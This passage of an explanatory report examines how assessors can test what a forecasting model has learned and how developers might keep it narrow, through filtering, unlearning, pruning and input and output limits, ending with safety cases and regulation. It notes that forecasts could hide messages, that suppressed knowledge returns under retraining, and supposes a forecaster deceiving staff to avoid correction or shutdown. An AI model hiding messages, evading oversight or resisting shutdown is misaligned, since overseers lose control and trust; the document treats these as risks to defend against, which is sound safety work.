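This shows that language models can use a sentence of text to adjust a numerical forecast. It doesn't show how often useful text exists, because the researchers chose tasks in which the text was essential. Evidence from working systems is mixed. A description of a new variant clearly improved PandemicLLM's COVID-19 forecasts, but written staff notes did little to improve JD's demand forecasts. PandemicLLM's earlier data contained nothing about the variant, whereas JD's other inputs already covered most of what its staff knew.

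### What breadth buys

These results strongly support the practical claim. Liptay and colleagues used one short prompt for every subject, and the best single model took a few minutes and cost about 55 cents per question. A model built only to forecast Nigerian strikes would need a long record of comparable strikes, which may not exist. Specialised models remain competitive in fields that have long records, such as retail and share trading.

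The evidence for the marginal claim is weaker. Search clearly improves forecasts, and so does text that contains information missing from the numerical data. But forecasts also improved when a different Gemini model made better use of the same information, and on market questions most of the accuracy came from a single number.

This evidence gives little support to the claim that accurate forecasting in one field requires a model of the whole world. These systems need broad knowledge because they are asked about the whole world, and a forecaster that answered only one kind of question might need much less. Researchers have mostly compared broad systems with people and with one another, so we can't tell from the results how a well-built narrow system would have scored. On market questions, the copier beat most entries on the leaderboard without any model of the events.

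Accuracy on ordinary questions also does not guarantee a causal model like the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Current systems are probably better, but the researchers Alexander spoke to still thought they were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is now testing this skill with a strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

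## How to test what a forecaster has modelled

Accuracy doesn't show what a system has learned, because very different internal models can produce the same forecasts. The retailer's system might predict cough-syrup sales by following influenza from city to city or by continuing the usual winter curve, and in most years the two approaches would give similar forecasts. An assessor with access to the trained system can train it briefly on something new, read its internal values, or change its inputs and see how the forecasts change. For each method, the assessor must first name a part of the world that the system might have modelled.

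### Test 1: train it on something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. If a forecaster contains a model of influenza, it should generalise from a few new examples in ways that fit that model.

The assessor first postulates a world model that assigns every input to a state. For influenza, the states might be "rising" and "falling", and many different sales histories could belong to each. The assessor then makes up many small data sets in which each history has a label, 0 or 1, that depends only on its state. A separate copy of the forecaster trains on each data set and then labels histories it has not trained on. Two scores summarise the results:

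- **Respecting state** measures how often a copy gives the same label to two histories in the same state.
- **Distinguishing state** measures how often a copy gives different labels to two histories in different states.

In this invented example, influenza is rising in regions A and B and falling in C and D. A and C are large cities, while B and D are small towns. The middle columns show the labels predicted for A, B, C and D. The best possible value for both scores is 1.

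| How the learner generalises | Rising = 1, falling = 0 | Rising = 0, falling = 1 | Both = 1 | Both = 0 | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By influenza | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| By size of town | 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same label for everything | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that labels regions by town size gives A and B the same label in two of the four data sets, which is no better than chance, so it scores 0 for respecting state. Its labels for regions in different states differ in 4 of 16 comparisons, half as often as the ideal learner's. The last row shows why the assessor needs both scores.

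### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would be. Newton's mechanics also gives the force on the planet, based on its mass, the sun's mass and the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's mechanics.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained copies of the network on 100 small data sets whose labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which make up the state in Newton's mechanics. The copies' predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states, and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

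Next they trained the network to output the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The task was feasible, because the same search found the correct law in all five samples when it was applied to a simple method that had the true masses and distances as inputs. The network behaved as if it had a separate set of rules of thumb for each part of the data.

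This test can be falsely reassuring, though, because a system can fail it despite containing the relevant knowledge. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text. Training a copy of a system also changes the copy, and *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation corrupts the physics a network has learned.

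A test can wrongly indicate that a forecaster has modelled a state if that state is too easy to confuse with something else. Influenza usually rises as the weather turns cold, so a forecaster that groups histories by season could score well on a test for influenza without any model of the disease.

Results from the board game Othello suggest that networks can learn to group boards by their legal next moves instead of modelling the full board. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. But it scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board, about the same as an untrained copy, and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, below the untrained copy's 0.84. It was especially likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting a legal next move doesn't require telling those boards apart, just as a demand forecaster can ignore differences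 that don't affect its forecast.

### How the training can bring out Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbital failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, and at the start of training it had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was too crude for it to calculate distances well. Using fewer bins, or plain numbers, fixed this.

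Using plain numbers created another problem, because small errors built up over a long forecast until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to cope with its own errors. It then forecast orbits well, but in effect it had reproduced Kepler's approach, since its internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

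The change that produced Newton's was to give the network only the last two positions instead of the last 100. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict any better, the network has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. With two positions, the R² for the force rose to 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

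So the original failure was not inevitable. But the network with 100 positions forecast more accurately than the one with two, which counts against the idea that better forecasts bring deeper models. Liu and colleagues also used an easier setting, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They found the force inside the network but did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so their result does not show that the network would have used the force to generalise to a new task.

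A small design choice, such as how much history the forecaster receives, can change what it models. An assessor therefore needs to repeat the tests after an upgrade, even if accuracy has barely changed.

### Test 2: read its internal values

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. A linear probe estimates some fact from a weighted sum of those numbers:

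estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The assessor fits the weights on some inputs and tests them on others, leaving the network itself unchanged.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues recovered the state of an Othello board from the activations of a network trained only on lists of moves, though they needed a nonlinear probe. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, works if it labels each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe can therefore fail only because the assessor described the fact in the wrong terms. Also in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from language models.

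A successful probe can be just as misleading, because the fact it finds may be obvious from the input. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) checks for this in a version of Toto, Datadog's forecaster for measurements of computer systems. The paper compares probes on Toto with models trained directly on the raw numbers, and with probes on a copy of Toto with random weights. The scores give every category equal weight, and a perfect score is 1.

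| Fact about the series | Probe on Toto | Best model using raw numbers | Probe on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or medium time between measurements | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 |
| Kind of system measured | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 |

The third row is closest to the assessor's question because it concerns what the numbers describe. A model trained on the raw numbers recognised databases and applications as well as Toto did, so the probe is not evidence of any knowledge beyond the input. A comparison with random weights alone would suggest that Toto had learned to recognise them. Probes can also succeed by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, in which researchers give each word a random label and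 see whether the probe can learn those too. An assessor could give the retailer's regions random labels and run the same check.

Probes on other forecasters mostly recover the shape of the data. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Pandey, Neog and Jajoo, 2025) reports that probes could read trends, jumps in level and the link between neighbouring values from the early layers of two pretrained models. The probes were less successful with the frequencies of cycles and with series that combined several patterns.

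Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, don't require researchers to choose a fact first. A second network learns to rewrite the forecaster's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers try to work out what each feature represents. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applied the method to a forecaster made by Amazon and removed features in 392 trials. The forecasts got worse every time, which shows that the forecaster uses the features but doesn't show what they represent. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that such features do not consistently beat simple probes on tasks where the fact is known in advance.

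### Stored but unused

Even a fact that appears only in the internal values may have no effect on the forecast. The usual check is to remove or change the part of the internal values that the probe relies on and see whether the forecast changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with a probe for truthfulness in a language model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

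Mavani and colleagues tried something similar on Toto by mixing in internal values from a series that was about to have a burst of activity. The probe's estimate of future bursts rose as intended, but the forecasts did not consistently become burstier. The probe was already weak (R² of about 0.11), so this is only modest evidence that Toto does not use the information.

A probe can also fail on internal values that a network uses. In networks that count objects in pictures, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found values that clearly affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster lacks a piece of knowledge.

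### Test 3: change its inputs

The easiest behavioural test is to ask about something outside the field. If the retailer's product contains a language model, correct answers to a few questions about chemistry or current politics would show that it has modelled more than demand. Poor answers would be less informative, because a model may not express everything it encodes. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode which of two things causes the other but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers. A purely numerical forecaster can't take such questions. It can be tested on series from other fields, but good forecasts there may show only that it has learned shapes common to many series.

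Altering the inputs tests whether a forecaster has learned how something works or only what usually happens. *WhatIf-Bench* uses simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks to compare events that repeat past input values with events that go beyond them. Compared with a forecast that repeats the last value, Claude Opus 4.8 reduced error by 85% on repeated events but by only 50% on new ones. Linear regression reduced error by 49% on repeated events and increased it by 7% on new ones. When five inputs changed at once, Opus reduced error on new events by 19%.

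A steep drop suggests that the forecaster has no dependable model of the mechanism, but it may just have had too little evidence. Opus reduced error on new events by 24% when given one past event, and by 58% when given the largest number. A forecaster can also pass without modelling the mechanism, because a straight line extrapolates perfectly if the true relationship is straight.

An assessor can also simulate an intervention to see whether the forecaster mistakes a correlation for an effect. A forecaster could make this mistake if the retailer advertises most heavily in weeks when demand is high anyway. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, generated series in which a third variable drives both a control, such as advertising, and the outcome. Bai also generated matching series in which the control depends only on chance and its own past values. In both sets, raising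 the control by one unit causes the outcome to rise by one unit.

A forecaster that had identified the effect would estimate it as 1 both times. Chronos-2 estimated 0.75 for the series with the random control and 1.72 for the others, although it had the third variable's history as an input. When the control had no effect, all four forecasters in the study still estimated an effect of between 0.44 and 0.72. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) says that a model that forecasts an industrial plant well may still be unable to answer what-if questions about it.

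Bai then used a linear probe on Chronos-2's internal values, which could tell the two kinds of series apart 96% of the time and recover the true effect with an R² of 0.71 to 0.80. Ordinary statistics calculated from the input did better, so the network had mostly kept this information rather than discovered it, and its forecasts made little use of it. But a few minutes of further training on a laptop, using 3,000 artificial series, closed up to 83% of the gap between its two answers. If the retailer or a thief could retrain a forecaster, an assessor should therefore not be much reassured to find that it doesn't use information it has stored.

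The last behavioural test measures learning speed. The assessor trains the forecaster and an untrained copy on an unrelated task and compares how quickly they improve. If the forecaster improves much faster, that suggests it had already learned something useful. In Othello, the transformer trained on moves learned to identify which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained copy. It had scored no better than the untrained copy on inductive bias, so an assessor who relied on those scores alone would have missed useful knowledge.

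Fast learning can also make a forecaster seem to have modelled more than it has. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that carefully designed starting weights can speed up training by themselves. Having already learned the shapes of time series can do the same. A fairer comparison would therefore include a network of the same design trained only on simulations.

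### Testing the retailer's forecaster

Suppose the assessor suspects that the retailer's forecaster contains a model of influenza epidemics. The forecaster is a numerical network, pretrained on many kinds of time series and then trained on the retailer's sales, prices and holidays. The assessor has hospital records for comparison. The results below are invented.

| Test | Forecaster | Comparison |
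|---|---|---|
| Respects / distinguishes influenza state | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.65 for an untrained copy |
| Respects / distinguishes level of winter-remedy sales | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.40 / 0.65 for an untrained copy |
| Probe for hospital admissions (R²) | 0.80 | 0.78 from the sales figures alone |
| Increase in cough-syrup error after removing what the probe reads | 4% | 0.2% after removing something random |
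| Error in predicting next month's admissions by city | 30% | 30% from extending each city's cough-syrup sales |
| Predicted fall in tissue sales if the price doubles | 12% | 35% in a real price trial |
| Examples needed to learn to forecast road traffic | 300 | 3,000 for an untrained copy, 320 for one trained on simulations |

The probe recovers hospital admissions from a system that is supposed to model only demand, and it can recover them almost as well from the sales figures alone. Removing the admissions signal from the forecaster makes its cough-syrup forecasts worse, so the forecaster does use it. But when the forecaster learns something new, it groups regions by how much winter medicine they are buying, and it predicts outbreaks no better than someone extending the sales curve. By the standard set at the start, it has a useful summary of winter illness and not a model of an epidemic.

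The price result shows that the forecaster lacks a reliable causal model of even part of its own field. That is mildly reassuring about its breadth, but the retailer should not use the forecaster to set prices. In the traffic test, most of its head start over an untrained copy probably comes from familiarity with the shapes of series, because the network trained on simulations learned almost as quickly. If the assessor had compared the forecaster only with the untrained copy, the result would have suggested wide knowledge.

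None of this shows that the forecaster models only demand. The assessor has tested for one epidemic, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model that somebody has specified. No assessor can test for everything a system might have learned, so it makes sense to start with the knowledge that would be most dangerous, such as how the retailer's computer network is arranged or when staff check the forecasts.

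The assessor also needs to know that the tests would detect an epidemic model if the forecaster had one. One way to check is to train a second copy on hospital records, confirm that it can predict outbreaks, and run the same tests on it. If its scores barely differ from the original's, the tests provide very little evidence that the original has no epidemic model.

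## How to keep a forecaster narrow

Tests can miss things, so it helps to limit the system from the start. The developer can restrict its training data, the information it receives in use, its outputs, and its connections to people and other programs. Only the limit on training data directly supports the retailer's claim, which is about what the system knows. The other limits restrict what it can do with that knowledge.

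### Training only on the field

The obvious way to get a narrow forecaster, training it only on its own field, may fail. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes an artificial task on which narrow training fails completely.

Each input is a row of 64 ones and zeros, plus four switches. Each switch stands for a fixed set of four positions in the row, which the network has to learn. If one switch is on, the network must predict whether the number of ones in that set is odd. If all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. The 16-position version is very hard to learn directly. Changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the answer, so a network that has found 15 of the positions still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

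Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the four easy versions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. They typically needed fewer than 200 million examples, and only a fifth of those were of the hard version. They probably solved the four small problems first and then combined the answers.

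This result supports the practical claim, because a developer who insisted on narrow data would have failed at a task that broader data made feasible. It gives much weaker support to the strong claim, because the extra data covered only the parts of the task, and a program of a few lines could do the hard version perfectly with no training. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text.

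A demand forecaster can learn most of its simpler skills, such as following a weekly cycle, from the retailer's own records. It can learn many of the others from simulated data, as the epidemic forecaster Mantis did. A developer can therefore often add a wider range of patterns to the training data without adding facts about the world. Keeping the forecaster narrow should reduce accuracy only slightly when the records are long and conditions are ordinary, but the loss will be larger when something happens that neither the records nor the simulator covers.

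### Cutting down a general model

A developer can also start with a general model and remove what the task doesn't need. Pruning deletes neurons or other components, usually those whose removal least reduces performance on the narrow task. A little more training then restores the lost performance.

Skills are usually spread across a network and overlap, which makes them hard to separate by pruning. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of the switch task, then pruned them to keep one family. The other family often partly survived, and how much depended on the network's random starting weights. After an extra round of training that penalised the network for every neuron it used, they could no longer recover the unwanted skill in the networks they tested this way.

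They then tried to make a language model that only had to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning a Llama model with a billion parameters gave better results than training a new model from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a new, smaller model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities. These results also support the practical claim. But after some retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, and the researchers did not check whether the pruned models had lost their other skills. An assessor therefore still needs evidence that a retailer's forecaster is narrow, even if the retailer made it small by pruning a general model.

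Unlearning changes a model's weights, but not its size, so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. The usual methods mostly suppress knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, one of the best of these methods, on language models. Its effect quickly wore off under further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to the suppressed subject.

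Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found something similar in chess. They made trained models unlearn how to respond to check, then resumed training without scoring any replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models again put 81% to 91% of their probability on legal replies, counting only legal replies and moves that left the king in danger. Models that had never learned the skill barely changed.

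Companies such as Decathlon routinely retrain their forecasters, and an ordinary update could unintentionally bring back knowledge that the developer had suppressed.

### Leaving knowledge out

Filtering removes a subject from the training data before the model can learn it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a hazardous area of biology when training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched each document for listed terms. In the stricter version, it discarded every document with two or more of them, about 8% of the main training collection. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did no worse on general tests. They also resisted relearning the omitted subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on it.

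Removing whole documents is a crude way to keep a subject out of training data, because the subject also turns up in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English pages. They removed only the medical words and phrases from each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then scored near chance on two medical exams. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the compute. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject, and had no measurable effect on its ability in more distant subjects.

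The filter also has to recognise the subject, which is difficult. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Their own method tolerates such mistakes better:

1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. Examples that clearly belong to the subject may change only the reserved part.
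3. Examples that clearly don't belong to it pass through the network with the reserved part switched off.
4. Doubtful examples may change anything, but in practice those about the unwanted subject mostly change the reserved part.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of other knowledge, it removed more biology than filtering did, and it made training on everything else about 6% slower.

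Leaving a subject out of the training text makes it slower to learn later, but seldom very slow. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone. It still needed only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text used to train it.

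Marosi and Antal's results are also discouraging for anyone who wants to exclude a subject permanently. They cut the programming language Rust to 3% of its usual share of the training text for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered one. When they restored the missing text, the model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In their other experiments, relearning took less training as the model improved at everything else.

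Specialised models behave similarly. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left one broad group of proteins out of the training data. Accuracy fell on that group and hardly changed on others, but later training on the omitted data restored the lost accuracy. An assessor should therefore ask who can retrain the retailer's forecaster, and on what data.

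### What the remaining data give away

Even a perfect filter leaves indirect evidence of what it removed. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check, then tested them on the first check in new games. In 65% to 68% of games, the models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies, almost as often as models trained on ordinary games (68% to 71%). Most of what makes a good reply to check also makes a good move elsewhere. The rule that a player must get out of check was harder to infer. One model that had never been scored on replies to check gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check.

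In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can also work out a fact that no single document contains. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food. Other models learned from single coin flips whether a coin was biased. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe the behaviour they were being trained to display. The inferences in *Connecting the Dots* were unreliable for smaller models and complicated facts. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, and current models are much stronger than either.

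The Paris result depended on what the model had already learned. A network trained only on distances might infer where City 50337 lay relative to the others, but it couldn't have named the city or its food. Similarly, a numerical demand forecaster can form an internal variable that tracks influenza, but it has no medical knowledge to connect it to.

Both experiments support Yudkowsky's doubt that a developer can remove one area of fact from a system that predicts everything else well. The information measures introduced earlier quantify the difficulty. Let Y be the forecast target, Z the excluded fact and X everything the system still has. Without Z, an ideal forecaster loses I(Y; Z | X) bits per forecast, but the system can still infer the I(X; Z) bits that X reveals about Z. The exclusion therefore changes nothing if X reveals Z completely. If X reveals nothing about Z, the exclusion works,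 and the forecaster loses whatever Z would have added.

Exclusion should therefore work best for facts that leave few traces, and facts about the future leave almost none in text from the past. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested models trained only on text from before a chosen year. The models correctly answered 76 of 80 questions about major events before that year, and none could name a later president or event. But later text is hard to keep out of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

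Yudkowsky wanted exclusions partly to stop an AI from modelling human minds well enough to manipulate its programmers. A demand forecaster can't avoid modelling people to some extent, because every sales record results from human choices. But weekly totals reveal very little about any one person, and a developer can leave out individual customers' histories.

Yudkowsky also wanted the exclusion to last, so that the system would still avoid modeling the forbidden region even if it could change itself. None of these methods achieves that, because a filtered model readily learns the missing subject once it has the data. They do provide the partial exclusion that he thought might be good enough in practice, as long as somebody controls what the system learns next.

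### Limits on inputs and outputs

A developer can limit a numerical forecaster to a fixed list of input columns. How much accuracy this loses depends on what is left out. The loss was small when JD's demand forecaster ran without promotions, weather and page views, and severe when Bridgewater's event forecaster ran without search. Removing information can occasionally help. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a test by Glasserman and Lin in which hiding company names in headlines improved a language model's trading results on past data, apparently because the names had interfered with its predictions.

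Input limits can fail in two ways. The permitted columns may reflect events outside the field, as the price of crude oil does. The system may also have already learned what the developer is trying to withhold, and telling it not to use that knowledge is a weak safeguard. *Reading or Remembering?* cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, who found that language models recalled past economic figures even when told to respect a historical cut-off.

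Limits on a forecaster's output don't reduce its accuracy if they follow from something that can't change. Capping forecast cases at the size of the population would have prevented the absurd epidemic forecasts that Merrill and colleagues recorded. A rule that oil prices can't be negative looked just as safe until April 2020, when US oil futures fell below zero. Similarly, capping sales forecasts at twice last year's peak might improve them in most years but leave shops short of stock in a pandemic.

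Allowing only numbers as output prevents the forecaster from chatting with staff, but the numbers could still carry a lot of hidden information. Suppose a retailer forecasts a million products for 12 weeks, with nine quantiles for each product and week, making 108 million numbers. If each can be anything from 0 to 9,999, together they could hold about 180 megabytes, enough for a small library. Rounding to two significant figures would reduce this capacity by about two-fifths and change each number by less than 5%, which is small compared with Decathlon's 28% error. There is no evidence that any demand forecaster hides messages in its forecasts, and a message would matter only if something at the other end could read it, so safety also depends on what reads the forecasts.

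### When a language model runs the forecaster

Suppose the retailer keeps its numerical forecaster unchanged and adds an assistant built on a general language model. A manager asks the assistant what to do about a threatened dock strike. It searches the news, uses what it finds to set assumptions about deliveries and prices, runs the forecaster 200 times and recommends a plan. If it has permission, it also places the orders.

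The forecaster's weights haven't changed, and every test on it would give the same result as before. But the combined system also has information about unions, rivals and probably the retailer's own staff, and it can use the forecaster to compare the consequences of its plans. It is a general system with a narrow component, so the retailer's claim to model only demand is no longer true of the system it runs.

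O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to omit a subject did badly on questions about it, but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A search tool could supply such passages, so a developer who filters the training data and then connects the model to the open web undoes much of the filtering's effect. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. No combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

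The assessor therefore has to decide what belongs to the system by how its parts can affect one another. The system should include any program that decides what to ask the forecaster, uses general knowledge to prepare its inputs, acts on its outputs before a person has checked them, or can change its weights. The small language model that converts JD's staff notes counts as part of the system. A weather service that sends the same columns every day, regardless of the forecasts, can be left out. A language model that once wrote the forecasting program, as in Google's ERA system, is left out while the program runs unchanged, but included if it rewrites the program every week.

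An assessor can treat the system as ending at a human reviewer only if the reviewer checks what passes through. Someone who approves 3,000 orders in an eight-hour day has less than ten seconds for each, so an assessor should treat those orders as automatic.

### Choices for three forecasters

An event forecaster that answers questions about the whole world can't have narrow knowledge, so its developer has to rely more on limiting its tools and authority. Developers of demand and epidemic forecasters have more choice in how to keep them narrow. The costs in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence from each field.

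| | Demand | Epidemic | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The retailer's own records and simulated series | Simulated outbreaks and past case counts | General text with the most dangerous subjects filtered out |
| Inputs in use | Sales, prices, promotions and holidays, with no free text | Cases, hospital admissions and each variant's share of cases | The question and documents from approved sources |
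| Outputs | Quantiles for each product and week | Case counts no higher than the population | A probability and brief reasons |
| Connections | An ordering program with a maximum order size | A report to health officials | A person who reads the forecast, with no accounts or other tools |
| Likely cost in accuracy | Small in ordinary weeks, larger in a crisis | Small over a few weeks, larger when a new variant appears | Moderate with approved sources, severe with no recent news |
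| Most likely way to fail | Somebody later adds a general assistant | Staff use a general model to turn reports into inputs | The documents supply the knowledge that the filter removed |

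## Writing a safety case that rests on domain restriction

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The retailer's claim that its forecaster is safe because it models only demand is a safety case that lacks most of the necessary steps. Several proposals and laws also treat narrow systems leniently, but each defines "narrow" differently.

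### Proposals and laws that depend on narrowness

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (acting without oversight), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He would make the developers of such systems strictly liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing in an approved safety case that its system is weak, passive or narrow. By narrow, he means having "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations", for which the developer specifically designed and trained the system.

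Aguirre also proposes a licensing scheme whose requirements grow with the number of these properties a system has. He lists financial trading bots as strongly autonomous, so a trading bot as good as human experts would have two of the properties. Its developer would need to register it before training and pay for independent safety audits, however narrow it was. He warns that pushing one property very far tends to raise the others. Driving illustrates both this warning and the marginal claim, because it is nominally a narrow task, but a system needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough.

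Other advocates of specialised AI expect it to stay harmless. They argue that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't need a world model that includes itself, so it won't try to protect itself or gain power as a means to some other end. This is persuasive for proteins, which fold the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts, but less so for demand or epidemics, because people act on the forecasts and can change the outcome.

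*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe, but either country could veto them. The developer of a large narrow system could therefore ask for an exception but would have no right to one. The draft also restricts research, while trying to leave room for "safe and beneficial narrow AI models".

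Most numerical forecasting models wouldn't need an exception. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each item of data. TimesFM-3 has 330 million parameters and a trillion training values, so one pass through the data would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the level at which monitoring would begin. The treaty would not apply to such a model because it is small, regardless of what it had learned. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

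The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically on weather patterns with 10²⁴ FLOP, which falls outside the rules because it can't generate any of these things. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute is also outside the rules, even though it generates text, if it can "only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". A model below the compute threshold can still count as general-purpose if it does many different tasks well.

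These guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ FLOP as the current threshold in July. It also describes an amendment that postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in certain products.

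For those high-risk uses, draft guidance from May 2026 relies heavily on how a provider describes its product. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. This gives a company a legal reason to describe its forecaster as narrow, so an assessor should give the description little weight as evidence.

None of these rules tests the retailer's claim, which is about knowledge. The Commission looks mainly at competence, the draft treaty at computing power, and Aguirre at competence and authority. A forecaster could satisfy all of them and still contain information its owner would prefer to exclude.

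### The argument in four premises

To write out the retailer's argument in full, the assessor first has to list the harms that it should rule out. Suppose these are that the forecaster attacks the company's computers, or deceives staff so that they can't correct it or switch it off. The argument then has four premises:

1. **Knowledge:** the system doesn't know certain things, such as how to write malicious software, how the company's network is arranged or when staff check the forecasts.
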